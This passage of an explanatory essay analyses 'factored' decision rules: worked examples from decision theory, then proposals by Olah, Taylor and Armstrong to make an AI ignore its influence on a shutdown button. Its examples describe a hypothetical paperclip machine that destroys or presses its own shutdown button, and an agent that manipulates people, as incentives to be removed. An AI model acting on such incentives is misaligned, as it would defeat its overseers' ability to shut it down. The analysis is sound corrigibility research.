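# When Splitting One Decision into Counterfactual Parts Lowers an Agent's Real Expected Utility

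## One decision treated as two

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will follow. Normally, the agent's choice enters the calculation once. The agent works out what would happen if it took each available action, then compares the results. An agent factors its decision when, in calculating, it treats that one decision as two or more that it can adjust separately: the action it takes, and a copy of that action to which some part of the world responds. In reality the copy always matches the action, so some of the cases in the calculation cannot happen, and an agent that takes them into account may choose badly. The idea in this form dates from 2016, when Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, and soon after them Stuart Armstrong, looked for ways to make an AI system pursue a goal while ignoring its own influence through one chosen channel, such as a shutdown button.

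### Expected utility, with one action and with two

A utility is a number for how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If the walker takes it, they stay dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 in any weather. If they leave it at home, they either get wet in the rain, with a utility of 0, or stay dry and unencumbered, with a utility of 10. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is better, with an expected utility of 5.

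Many decisions affect the thing the agent is unsure about, and a familiar mistake is to ignore that effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely, whereas carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts the chance of passing at 0.9 with study and 0.2 without. For a student who studies, passing is worth 1 and failing is worth −8. For one who has fun instead, passing is worth 5 and failing is worth −2. Studying then has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6.

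Let B, the ignored variable, stand for the part of the world whose dependence on the action a factored calculation leaves out. For the student, B is whether he passes. With a for the action and u for the utility, ordinary expected utility is

EU(a) = Σ_b P(B=b | a) × E[u | B=b, a]

In words: for each value b that B might take, multiply its probability given the action by the utility to expect given both that value and the action, then add up the products. The action appears in two places, once in the odds of B and once in the worth of the result. Nothing in the arithmetic stops anyone from writing a different action in each place, and doing so gives the two-slot value:

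V(a, a') = Σ_b P(B=b | a') × E[u | B=b, a]

This is the expected utility if the agent does a while B behaves as if it had done a'. The student has four such values.

| | Chance of passing as if he studies (0.9) | Chance of passing as if he does not (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| He studies | 0.1 | −6.2 |
| He does not study | 4.3 | −0.6 |

The 4.3, for example, is 5 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.1. The two expected utilities from before are on the diagonal, where a and a' are the same action. This is always the case, because V(a, a) is the formula for EU(a). The formula works because an average can be taken in stages, first by finding the expected utility within each value of B and then by averaging those figures, weighted by how likely each value is given a. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* derives the same identity for any way of dividing up the possibilities, and it holds however strongly B depends on the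 action.

If B responds to the action the agent actually takes, only the diagonal cases can occur. The examiner marks the paper the student actually writes, so a student can't combine the leisure of a week off with the preparation of a week of study. An agent's real value is the expected utility it actually gets, which under this condition is a diagonal entry, or an average of diagonal entries if the agent chooses by lottery. Its fictional value is the expected utility given by the factored calculation, which includes off-diagonal cases. If B does not depend on the action, as with the umbrella and the rain, the columns are identical and factoring changes nothing.

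An unfactored agent picks the action with the highest real expected utility, here studying. The student in the encyclopedia's example instead compares the two actions within each column. Not studying has the higher value in both the first column (4.3 to 0.1) and the second (−0.6 to −6.2), so he doesn't study and gets a real value of −0.6. The loss is the unfactored agent's real value minus the factored agent's, or 0.1 − (−0.6) = 0.7.

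Off-diagonal values are meaningful, and statisticians compute them on purpose. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) describes the natural direct effect, which is the effect of a treatment on an outcome while some intermediate variable stays at the level it had before the treatment. When no hidden factor confounds the comparison, this is V(treated, untreated) minus V(untreated, untreated). Dropping one's studies has a natural direct effect of 4.3 − 0.1 = 4.2. This is a fair measure of what the free time is worth with the chance of passing held at 0.9, but a poor forecast of what the student will get by taking the time off.

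### Conditioning and intervening

The vertical bar in these formulas means conditioning, so P(B=b | a) is the probability of b given the information that the agent does a. Learning that something is true can have different implications from making it true. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) uses a garden sprinkler to show the difference. The season influences both whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, and both rain and the sprinkler wet the pavement. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who turns it on can infer neither. Turning it on is written do(sprinkler = on). To compute its effects, one replaces the equation by which the season determines the sprinkler's state with "sprinkler = on" and leaves every other equation unchanged.

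Philosophers similarly distinguish two kinds of supposition. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of supposing that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we add this to what we already believe, including that Hitler used no such weapons, we conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, prevented their use. If we instead ask what would have happened if Germany had built them, we conclude that Hitler would probably have used them.

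The difference between conditioning and intervening matters in two places in V, the first of which is the action. If B is an opponent who reacts to what the agent does, P(B=b | a) and P(B=b | do(a)) will usually agree. If B is a prediction that someone made yesterday, they differ, because the action is evidence about the prediction but intervening on the action does not change it. Evidential decision theory evaluates acts by conditioning on them, causal decision theory evaluates them by their causal effects, and proponents of the two theories disagree about which is rational. The unfactored agent counts correlations as well as effects, so its expected utility uses conditioning. This determines what the loss measures but does not settle which theory is right.

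The other place is B itself. Olah and Taylor wrote their version of the two-slot value with do(B=b), which treats B as set by an outside intervention. The diagonal then equals ordinary expected utility only when setting B and observing B have the same implications for the outcome. Pearl states this condition as the second of his three rules for manipulating such expressions. Here it requires that, once the action is fixed, no hidden factor influences both B and the outcome.

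The two versions of V can differ when a hidden factor affects both B and the utility. Suppose a fair coin determines B, and the utility is 1 if B matches the coin and 0 otherwise. B always matches the coin, so the actual utility is always 1. Under do(B=heads), B is fixed at heads while the coin keeps its even odds, so the computed value drops to 1/2 and even the diagonal is wrong. The examples below have no such hidden factor, so the two versions of V agree.

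### The opponent who copies

To choose an action using the two-slot value, an agent also needs a rule for filling the second slot. Armstrong's *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* compares two such rules. Armstrong's own rule fixes a probability distribution over actions in advance, lets B respond to it, and optimises only the action in the first slot. Olah and Taylor's rule uses one distribution for both slots and accepts it only if changing the first copy alone would bring no improvement.

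The equilibrium rule borrows from game theory. A mixed strategy is a lottery over actions, such as tossing a coin to decide between two of them. A best reply to a strategy does at least as well against it as any other strategy would. A symmetric equilibrium is a strategy that is a best reply to itself, so if both players use it, neither can gain by switching alone. We can picture the factored decision as a game between a player who picks a and a player who picks a'. The rule selects a symmetric equilibrium of that game, and at least one always exists when there are finitely many actions. The second player exists only in the calculation, since the real decision is made by one agent that acts once.

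The smallest example comes from a comment under Olah and Taylor's post. An agent outputs 0 or 1, and an opponent sees the output and copies it. The agent's utility is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. If B is the opponent's digit, V(0, 1) and V(1, 0) are 1, and the diagonal entries V(0, 0) and V(1, 1) are 0.

Suppose the agent outputs 1 with probability p, and assumes that B is 1 with the same probability whichever digit it considers outputting. Outputting 0 then seems to have expected utility p, the chance of a mismatch, and outputting 1 seems to have expected utility 1 − p. The agent would prefer to output 0 if p is above 1/2 and 1 if p is below 1/2, so only p = 1/2 is a best reply to itself. At p = 1/2, the agent computes an expected utility of 1/2 for either output.

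It gets 0, every time. The opponent copies the digit after the agent's coin has landed, so the digits never differ. For a mixed strategy that gives each action a the probability d(a), the two calculations are:

fictional value = Σ_a Σ_a' d(a) × d(a') × V(a, a')

real value = Σ_a d(a) × V(a, a)

The first expression treats the action and its copy as two separate tosses of the same coin, when there is only one toss. In this game, the first expression equals 2p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2, and the second equals 0 for every p.

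The answer would change with a different opponent. If he knew only the agent's odds and tossed his own coin to choose a digit, he would mismatch half the time, and the agent's estimate of 1/2 would be correct. An off-diagonal case is therefore fictional when B responds to the agent's action itself, but it can occur when B responds only to the agent's odds.

The agent facing the copier has a false estimate but loses nothing. Both outputs actually yield 0, so it has no better action to pass over, and an unfactored agent would also get 0. The student, by contrast, predicts his result correctly but loses 0.7. Idleness is a best reply to itself, since −0.6 beats −6.2 in the second column, and a student who follows the equilibrium rule will compute −0.6 and get exactly −0.6. Checking an agent's predictions against its results would therefore catch the error in the copier case but miss the student's.

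A false estimate and a loss can also occur together. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a demon that predicts which of three boxes (red, green or transparent) an agent will take, and fills them accordingly. The agent then takes one box.

| | Demon predicted red | Demon predicted green | Demon predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
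| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

The textbook describes the demon's powers as great. Assume for simplicity that she never errs and that utility is proportional to money. The only possible payoffs are then those on the diagonal, £120, £70 and £100, and an unfactored agent takes the red box. The equilibrium rule excludes choosing red for certain, because the green box looks £10 better given a prediction of red. It also excludes choosing green for certain, because both other boxes look better given a prediction of green.

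Taking red with probability 2/3 and green with probability 1/3 does satisfy the rule. Against a prediction with those odds, red seems to pay £120 × 2/3 + £90 × 1/3 = £110, green seems to pay £130 × 2/3 + £70 × 1/3 = £110, and the transparent box pays £100. The agent expects £110 but on average gets £120 × 2/3 + £70 × 1/3, about £103.33. It therefore overestimates its winnings by £6.67 and gets £16.67 less than the unfactored agent. The transparent box also satisfies the rule, since every box pays the same against a prediction of transparent. An agent that settles there expects and gets £100, £20 less than the unfactored agent.

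These losses are modest because the diagonal entries are close together (0.1 and −0.6 for the student, and £120, £100 and £70 for the boxes). The definition of V also allows entries that are far apart, which raises the questions of how much worse a factored agent can then do than an unfactored one, and why it would choose an action with such a low real value.

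## The three-action game: a loss without limit

A factored agent can do arbitrarily worse than an unfactored one. Armstrong showed this with a three-action game in a post of 28 April 2016 that followed *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*. Armstrong first writes five methods of choosing an action as versions of a single formula. One is ordinary expected utility maximisation, and the other four are ways of ignoring B.

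### One formula and five constraints

Let Q(a, a') be the weight that an agent's calculation gives to the case where it does a and B behaves as if it had done a'. The weights are never negative and they add up to 1, so Q is a joint probability distribution over the action and its copy. In general, the agent chooses Q to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ_a Σ_a' Q(a, a') × V(a, a')

It then takes each action with the probability Q gives that action in the first slot. The sum is the agent's fictional value. The methods differ only in the constraint they place on Q.

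The diagonal rule requires Q(a, a') to be 0 whenever a and a' differ. Only the terms Q(a, a) × V(a, a) remain, so Q is a lottery over actions. The sum is the lottery's real value if B responds to the action taken. An agent that follows this rule is the unfactored agent. If we picture the two slots as two players, they choose like people who know they are certain to make the same choice. Armstrong calls this the superrational choice.

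The unconstrained rule allows any Q. The agent acts as if it moves for both players, and it puts all the probability on a pair of moves with the highest V. Armstrong notes that little changes if the two slots must have independent distributions, Q(a, a') = R(a) × R'(a'), as long as the agent can choose both distributions. It can still reach a best pair by choosing one action with certainty in each slot.

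Under the shared-odds rule, the slots are independent but have the same distribution, so Q(a, a') = R(a) × R(a'). The agent picks the R that gives the highest sum. Any change to R changes the odds in both slots.

The equilibrium rule, from Olah and Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), also has Q(a, a') = R(a) × R(a'), but R must be a best reply to itself, so no other distribution S may do better in the first slot:

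Σ_a Σ_a' R(a) × R(a') × V(a, a') ≥ Σ_a Σ_a' S(a) × R(a') × V(a, a'), for every S

Olah and Taylor used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that such an R exists, and pointed out that a program for solving games can find it. If there are several, Armstrong lets the agent take the one with the highest fictional value.

The fixed-distribution rule has Q(a, a') = R(a) × R'(a'), where someone sets R' in advance and the agent optimises only R. Armstrong had arrived at it in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* by modifying ordinary expected utility, which weights each value of B by its probability given the action. Armstrong instead used the probability of B given only the background evidence, which amounts to deleting the arrow from the action to B in a causal diagram. But if B depends on what the agent does, assigning it a probability requires an assumption about what the agent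 will do. The formula therefore contains a hidden distribution over actions, which is R'. Armstrong suspected that the rule might behave oddly because there may be no natural way to choose R'. The later post suggests a default action or equal odds for every action as obvious candidates.

### What the rules choose in three small games

Armstrong compared the rules on three games with two actions each. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. Armstrong's own "skew coordination" game rewards players who choose differently. It is the game against the copying opponent, with actions l and r in place of 0 and 1.

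Armstrong gave payoffs only for skew coordination. The figures below for the other two games are typical. Each entry is the value to the first player, which is all that V records.

| Action and copy | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Skew coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag and stag; cooperate and cooperate; l and l | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Stag and hare; cooperate and defect; l and r | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hare and stag; defect and cooperate; r and l | 3 | 5 | 1 |
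| Hare and hare; defect and defect; r and r | 3 | 1 | 0 |

With these payoffs, the five rules lead to the following actions.

| Rule | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Skew coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | Stag | Cooperate | l, r or any mixture |
| Unconstrained | Stag, with stag as the copy | Defect, with cooperate as the copy | l with r as the copy, r with l as the copy, or a mixture of the two |
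| Shared-odds | Stag | Cooperate | l and r with probability 1/2 each |
| Equilibrium | Stag | Defect | l and r with probability 1/2 each |
| Fixed-distribution | Stag if R' gives stag a probability above 3/4, hare if below | Defect | l if R' favours r, r if R' favours l |

Armstrong reverses the last entry, so that the agent chooses r when R' favours r. This looks like a slip, since the payoff for r against r is 0.

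The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference between the rules most clearly. Suppose B responds to the agent's actual action, as in the philosophers' version where the other player is the agent's exact twin. The only possible payoffs are then 3 and 1, and the unfactored agent cooperates and gets 3. An agent following the unconstrained rule expects 5, because it imagines defecting against a copy that cooperates, while an agent following the equilibrium rule expects 1. Both get 1, which is 2 less than the unfactored agent gets.

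Whether the shared-odds agent cooperates depends on the payoffs. Suppose it is certain to cooperate and considers defecting with a small probability e. Because the odds change in both slots, roughly 2e of the probability moves from mutual cooperation to the two unequal outcomes, about e to each. This raises the agent's expected payoff only if its payoffs in the two unequal outcomes add up to more than twice its payoff for mutual cooperation. In the table they add up to 5 + 0 = 5, which is less than 2 × 3 = 6, so the agent cooperates.

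If we raise the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 8, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the condition fails. With p as the probability of cooperating, the fictional value is

3p² + 8p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 6p − 4p²

This is highest at p = 3/4, where it equals 3.25. The real value there is 3 × 3/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 2.5, so the agent gets 0.5 less by sometimes defecting than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. Armstrong has the shared-odds agent cooperate without stating the condition, though many accounts of the repeated dilemma include it in the definition of the game.

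In the stag hunt, the equilibrium rule works well only because Armstrong added a way of choosing between equilibria. Hare is also a best reply to itself, since it yields 3 against hare while stag yields 0. An agent that settled on hare would get 3, one less than the unfactored agent gets.

None of the rules lowers the agent's expected utility in skew coordination, where both diagonal entries are 0. A large loss requires very low diagonal entries for l and r, and a better action that the agent doesn't choose.

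### Adding a third action

Armstrong's larger game keeps l and r, raises the stakes, and adds an action c. W stands for a large number.

| | Copy is l | Copy is r | Copy is c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does l | −W | W + 1 | 0 |
| Agent does r | W + 1 | −W | 0 |
| Agent does c | 0 | 0 | −1 |

We can again picture B as an opponent who watches the agent's action and copies it. The possible results are then −W, −W and −1. An unfactored agent chooses c and gets −1. None of the four factored rules ever leads an agent to choose c.

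The highest entry, W + 1, occurs in the two cells where one slot holds l and the other holds r. Under the unconstrained rule, moving weight to those cells from any other cell raises the sum, so the agent ends up doing l or r.

The equilibrium and fixed-distribution rules never choose c, because a fair coin toss between l and r does better against any distribution over the columns. The coin toss is worth (−W + W + 1)/2 = 1/2 against a copy playing l, 1/2 against a copy playing r by symmetry, and 0 against a copy playing c. The corresponding values for c are 0, 0 and −1, so the coin toss is better by at least 1/2 in every column.

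Under the fixed-distribution rule, the agent compares l, r and c against a given R'. The coin toss is worth the average of l and r, so the better of those two is worth at least as much as the coin toss:

max(value of l, value of r) ≥ (R'(l) + R'(r))/2 ≥ 0

Since c is always worth less than the coin toss, the agent does l or r whatever R' is. This is true even if R' gives c a probability of 1, as it would if someone had chosen c as a safe default. Against a copy of c, l and r each seem to be worth 0 and c only −1, so the agent does not follow the default.

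Under the equilibrium rule, R can include only l and r, because c is never a best reply. As in the game against the copier, R is then a best reply to itself only if it plays l and r with equal probability.

This comparison does not cover the shared-odds rule, under which both slots change together. Defecting also beats cooperating in every column of the prisoner's dilemma, yet the shared-odds agent can cooperate. So let s be the total probability of l and r, and x the probability of l. The fictional value is

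−W(x² + (s − x)²) + 2(W + 1)x(s − x) − (1 − s)²

For any given s, this is highest when the agent splits s evenly, with x = s/2. The terms in W then cancel, leaving s²/2 − (1 − s)². This expression rises with s up to s = 1, so the agent again tosses a fair coin between l and r and never does c.

| Rule | Action | Fictional value | Real value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | c | −1 | −1 | 0 |
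| Unconstrained | l or r | W + 1 | −W | W − 1 |
| Shared-odds | l or r, 1/2 each | 1/2 | −W | W − 1 |
| Equilibrium | l or r, 1/2 each | 1/2 | −W | W − 1 |
| Fixed-distribution | l or r | From 0 to W + 1, depending on R' | −W | W − 1 |

When W is 1,000, the loss is 999, and raising W makes it as large as we like. The loss can never exceed the gap between the best and worst diagonal entries, so limiting utilities would also limit it. The agents that toss a coin compute a value of 1/2 whether W is 10 or 10 million, although their real results get worse as W increases.

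Better forecasting does not solve the problem either. A comment under *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* objects that a distribution fixed in advance need not match what the agent really does, so the odds it implies for B may have little to do with how B will behave. Another comment suggests using a reasonably well-calibrated predictor of the agent as R'. In the three-action game, suppose the predictor is perfectly calibrated, so that R' equals the distribution the agent uses. The agent's distribution must then be a best reply to itself, and the only such distribution is the even mixture of l and r. The agent still gets −W every time, because the calculation has the wrong connection between the action and B even though it has the right odds for l and r.

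### Whether the two slots are separate draws

A commenter under Armstrong's post of 28 April questioned whether the example showed anything bad. The commenter pointed out that if two agents each choose at random between l and r, each can expect 1/2, which is better than −1. Armstrong replied that the second player is only part of the model, so there are not two players. The commenter still could not see why the answer was −W rather than 1/2. Armstrong answered that the real utility lies on the diagonal, where a = a', because letting them differ is a fiction used to factor out B.

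The commenter then argued more carefully that nothing in the setup prevents the players from having independent random bits, but that these methods assume such bits even when they do not exist. When the bits do not exist, the commenter said, the fault lies with that assumption rather than with the constraints on Q, so the example does not count against the methods. Armstrong disagreed, and repeated that there is one agent with one real probability distribution, which the method has replaced with a distribution over pairs.

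Both calculations are correct, but they describe different versions of B. If B responds to the action itself, as the copying opponent did, the agent gets −W however its coin lands.

Now suppose that B never sees the action. Instead, B has a copy of the agent's program and runs it with a coin of its own. The two coins agree half the time, so the real value of the even mixture is (−W + W + 1)/2 = 1/2, as the commenter said. More generally, an agent with distribution R really gets

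Σ_a Σ_a' R(a) × R(a') × V(a, a')

The shared-odds agent maximises this sum. For this kind of B, the shared-odds rule is the correct calculation, and an unfactored agent would make the same choice. Doing c for certain would still yield −1, because B's copy of the program would also output c. Armstrong's post partly supports this reading, since it describes the shared-odds rule in terms of players who have their own sources of randomness but no joint one.

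However, the commenter's defence does not cover all the factored rules. If R' favours l, a fixed-distribution agent does r for certain. B's separate run of the same program then also outputs r, so the agent gets −W, whereas an unfactored agent would get 1/2. The loss is W + 1/2, slightly more than before. Likewise, if an unconstrained agent settles on doing l, with r as the copy, B's run outputs l.

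The equilibrium agent gets 1/2 in this game, but it can still lose in others. In the prisoner's dilemma it defects with certainty. B runs the same program and also defects, so the agent gets 1, whereas a program that always cooperated would get 3. Independent coins make no difference because neither program uses its coin. The agent's mistake is to consider changing its own odds while holding B's fixed, when any change to the program would change both. So the constraint on Q can cause a loss even when the assumption about randomness is true.

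Another comment under the post describes a game that leads two players to choose their moves with the same odds. An observer sees one move, which has a 50% chance of being either player's, and guesses whose it was. The second player wins if the guess is wrong. In every equilibrium, the second player uses the same mixed strategy as the first, since any difference in their odds would help the observer. The two may still make different moves in a given round, whereas an agent and an opponent who copies its action cannot.

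A mixture of the two situations is also possible. Let q be the probability that B sees the action, and suppose that B otherwise runs the program separately. The coin toss is then worth −qW + (1 − q)/2, and c is worth −1 in either case. The coin toss is better only if

q < 3/(2W + 1)

When W is 1,000, this requires q to be below about 0.0015, so a 1 in 600 chance that B sees the action is enough to make c the better choice. The commenter's defence works in practice only if B has almost no chance of seeing what the agent does, and that chance must be even smaller as W rises.

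Olah and Taylor's definition raises the same question. It draws one action from a distribution d and lets B respond to it, then draws another from a distribution d' and computes the outcome from that second action and B. A commenter on their post asks whether, when d' equals d, the two actions are the same action or only have the same distribution. To test an equilibrium, the agent must compare d with alternative choices of d' while B keeps responding to d. Two separate draws allow this comparison for any pair of distributions. But a person who watches a machine before deciding whether to press its shutdown button responds to what the machine actually does, so in reality there is only one draw.

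## The shutdown button: ignoring a channel on purpose

An unfactored machine takes account of the person watching it. If it expects to achieve more while running than after a shutdown, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. If its designers reward shutdown to cancel that reason but set the reward too high, it has a reason to press the button itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a general version of this, proved by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. It concerns an agent that can leave a button alone or make a press more or less likely. Under six assumptions about its preferences, the agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects without one, and reliably causes the press if it prefers what it expects after one. Most of the assumptions, such as transitivity, are familiar. The contentious one is that the agent has no objection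 to tampering itself and cares only about what follows.

A system that pursues a reward signal has a similar incentive, because it may be able to rewrite the program that computes the reward. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Olah and Taylor looked for a way to specify the goal of getting a high reward while ignoring any effect through that program. B is the state of the program, or of the shutdown button. The machine may correctly predict how its actions affect B, but it leaves that effect out when it compares the actions.

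### The objective and its fixed point

Olah and Taylor let C stand for the outcome and U(C) for its utility. For two distributions over actions, d and d', they define

v_d(d') = E[U(C)], with A drawn from d, B from P(B | do(A)), A' from d', and C from P(C | do(A'), do(B))

Here A' is the action and A is the copy to which B responds, so in the two-slot notation this is

v_d(d') = Σ_a Σ_a' d'(a) × d(a') × V(a, a')

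A distribution d is optimal if no d' makes v_d(d') larger than v_d(d). This is the equilibrium rule's condition that d be a best reply to itself.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a d exists when there are finitely many actions. Each d has at least one best reply, and a mixture of two best replies is also a best reply, so the collection of best replies to d is convex. Also, if a sequence of distributions approaches d, and best replies to them approach some d', then d' is a best reply to d. By Kakutani's theorem, if a rule with these properties assigns each point of a closed, bounded, convex set a collection of points from that set, then some point belongs to its own collection. The distributions over a finite list of actions form such a set, but the actions alone do not, so the argument works only if the agent can choose by lottery.

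### Ten paperclips or none

Olah and Taylor illustrate the rule with a machine that makes paperclips. If nobody presses the shutdown button, its utility is the number of paperclips. If the button is pressed, it gets utility for shutting down, and more if it did not press the button itself. The machine has four possible actions.

| Action | What happens to the button | Utility without a press | Utility after a press | Real value |
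|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Nobody presses it | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | The machine presses it | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | A human presses it | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Nobody can press it | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Let p be the probability of a press. If the machine holds p fixed, the four actions seem to be worth 10p, 5p, 10(1 − p) and 9(1 − p), in the order of the table. Pressing the button is worth half as much as shutting down, and destroying it is worth nine tenths as much as making ten paperclips. So neither form of tampering can be a best reply, even when p is 0 or 1, because one pair then ties at 0 but an action from the other pair is worth 10.

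This leaves shutting down and making ten paperclips. Neither is a best reply to itself. If the machine is sure to make ten paperclips, a press is certain and shutting down looks better. If it is sure to shut down, there will be no press and making ten paperclips looks better. The machine is indifferent when 10p = 10(1 − p), where p is the probability of a press, so p = 1/2. Since a press occurs only if the machine makes ten paperclips, the machine must make them half the time and shut down the other half, which gives a fictional value of 5.

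The rule's real value is 0, which the post does not compute. If the machine shuts down, it has made no paperclips and nobody presses the button. If it makes ten, a human presses the button and the paperclips no longer count. An unfactored agent destroys the button and gets 9, so the loss is 9. Tampering helps by making the button's state match what the machine then does. The rule does not count this benefit, so it mixes the two actions with the lowest diagonal entries and avoids the two with the highest.

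### Ten steps

Olah and Taylor then let the machine act ten times. At each step it can make a paperclip, press the button, destroy the button, or shut down for the rest of the game. Once the machine has made eight paperclips, a human presses the button unless the machine has destroyed it. The machine can see whether the button has been pressed. Its utility is the number of paperclips if the button is never pressed, and otherwise the number of steps it spends switched off. B is the record of presses over the ten steps, and the machine now chooses among policies, which are complete plans that may depend on what it sees.

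In the equilibrium Olah and Taylor proposed for this game, the machine makes seven paperclips and shuts down at step 8 half the time, and makes eight and shuts down at step 9 the other half. Only the eighth paperclip triggers a press, so p = 1/2. At this probability, a plan to make n paperclips and then shut down is worth n/2 + (10 − n)/2 = 5 for every n, and the post gives 5 as the best the machine can do.

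But the machine can watch the button. Suppose it makes eight paperclips and then looks. If someone has pressed the button, it shuts down for the last two steps and gets 2. If nobody has, it makes two more paperclips and gets 10. With B's odds fixed at 1/2, this policy seems to have an expected utility of 6, so the proposed mixture is not a best reply to itself.

A commenter under the post pointed out this failure, and a second worked out the correction. Pressing or destroying the button only wastes a step if B's odds are fixed, so we can ignore both. That leaves eleven policies, one for each n from 0 to 10. The machine makes n paperclips and then shuts down, but shuts down earlier if it sees a press. In each of these policies a press can occur only at step 8. Their values are:

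n ≤ 8: n(1 − p) + (10 − n)p = 10p + (1 − 2p)n

n = 9: 9(1 − p) + 2p = 9 − 7p

n = 10: 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p

If p is at most 1/2, the best policy is n = 10. But a machine that always follows it always makes an eighth paperclip, so p would be 1. If p is above 1/2, the first expression falls as n rises, which makes n = 0 the best of the policies up to 8. The policy n = 9 is worse than n = 10 unless p = 1, and in that case both are much worse than n = 0. So the machine must mix n = 0 and n = 10, and it is indifferent between them when

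10p = 10 − 8p, or p = 5/9

It therefore follows the ten-paperclip policy with probability 5/9 and shuts down immediately with probability 4/9. Its fictional value is 10 × 5/9 = 50/9, about 5.56. In reality, the ten-paperclip policy always leads to a press at step 8 and yields 2, while immediate shutdown yields 0, so the real value is 2 × 5/9 = 10/9, about 1.11. An unfactored agent gets 9, either by destroying the button and making nine paperclips or by pressing it and staying off for nine steps. The loss from factoring is 9 − 10/9 = 71/9, about 7.89.

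### Price and waste

The designers intended part of this loss. The unfactored agent gets 9 in both games by tampering with the button, which is what they wanted to prevent. They adopted the factored rule because they did not want the machine to maximise its utility function in full.

To separate the part of the loss they asked for from the rest, we find the best real value available to a machine that leaves the button alone. In the four-action game this value is 0, because both actions that leave the button alone yield 0. The whole loss of 9 therefore comes from leaving the button alone, and no other rule with the same restriction could do better.

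In the ten-step game, by contrast, a machine could make seven paperclips and stop, for a real value of 7, without touching the button. Leaving the button alone therefore requires giving up only 9 − 7 = 2, and the remaining loss of 53/9, about 5.89, is avoidable.

A machine that stops at seven to avoid a press is arguably still steering the human's decision. If the human presses at eight simply because eight paperclips are too many, stopping at seven is obedience. But the eighth paperclip may be how the human finds out that something is wrong, and then stopping at seven conceals the problem. A stricter designer might therefore also rule out stopping early to avoid a press. The best remaining policy is to carry on until the press and then shut down, which yields 2. The expected utility given up rises to 7, but 8/9 is still wasted, because 4 times in 9 the machine switches itself off when nobody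 has asked it to. It does so because it assumes a 5/9 chance of a press even while choosing the policy that rules one out.

Another comment under the post describes a case in which the machine loses utility for no benefit. The machine sees the result of a fair coin flip and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and a human presses the button if the coin landed heads. Unlike the other examples, this one has a common cause of B and the outcome. Suppose a paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and anything else is worth 0. The best policy is to make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, which averages 2.5. But Olah and Taylor's formula sets the button by intervention, which cuts its connection with the coin. The factored machine therefore treats the coin as irrelevant to the button, so it always makes a paperclip and averages 1.5. Ignoring the coin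 doesn't make anyone safer, because nothing the machine does here could influence the button.

Someone replied that this was the desired behaviour, since the coin matters only through the button. The commenter answered that designers also want the machine to notice signs of an approaching shutdown and limit the damage, without trying to influence whether the button is pressed. Olah and Taylor compare their rule with Armstrong's utility indifference, which adjusts utilities so that the machine gains nothing from the button being pressed or not pressed, but which has its own failures.

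### Following only some of the paths

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) list Taylor's 2016 post among the earlier proposals that their framework generalises. They divide the agent's environment into robust and delicate parts. A delicate part, such as a person's political beliefs, is hard to specify a reward for and easy for an agent to harm by deliberate manipulation. The agent maximises only the effect of its action that does not pass through the delicate part. Its designers choose a default action ā and evaluate each action a as if the delicate part developed as it would have under ā. In the two-slot notation, the agent maximises V(a, ā), so this is a fixed-distribution rule extended to decisions with many steps.

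Their example is an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path, so it expects no benefit from pushing, takes the long path and gets 1. By the reward function, it loses 9. Farquhar and colleagues write that the low return is "not a mistake", because the reward function does not include everything they care about. They then add a penalty of 11 for pushing, to represent what the designers want. The ordinary agent's score drops to −1 while the path-specific agent's stays at 1, so factoring gains 2 by that measure.

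The path-specific agent also avoids some of the paperclip machine's waste, because it observes the delicate part again at each step. In one version of the example, it acts at random with probability 0.1 at each step. If it pushes the person by accident, it takes the short path, since avoiding that path would no longer help anyone. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 including the penalty.

However, removing an agent's reason to influence something does not stop the influence. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a system that recommends articles to users who become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed the change in users' tastes with little effect on the accuracy of the recommendations. But tastes still drifted, as they did even when the system recommended articles at random. They conclude that the method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning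 that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm, and they regard stability as hard to prove.

### Learning about cases that never occur

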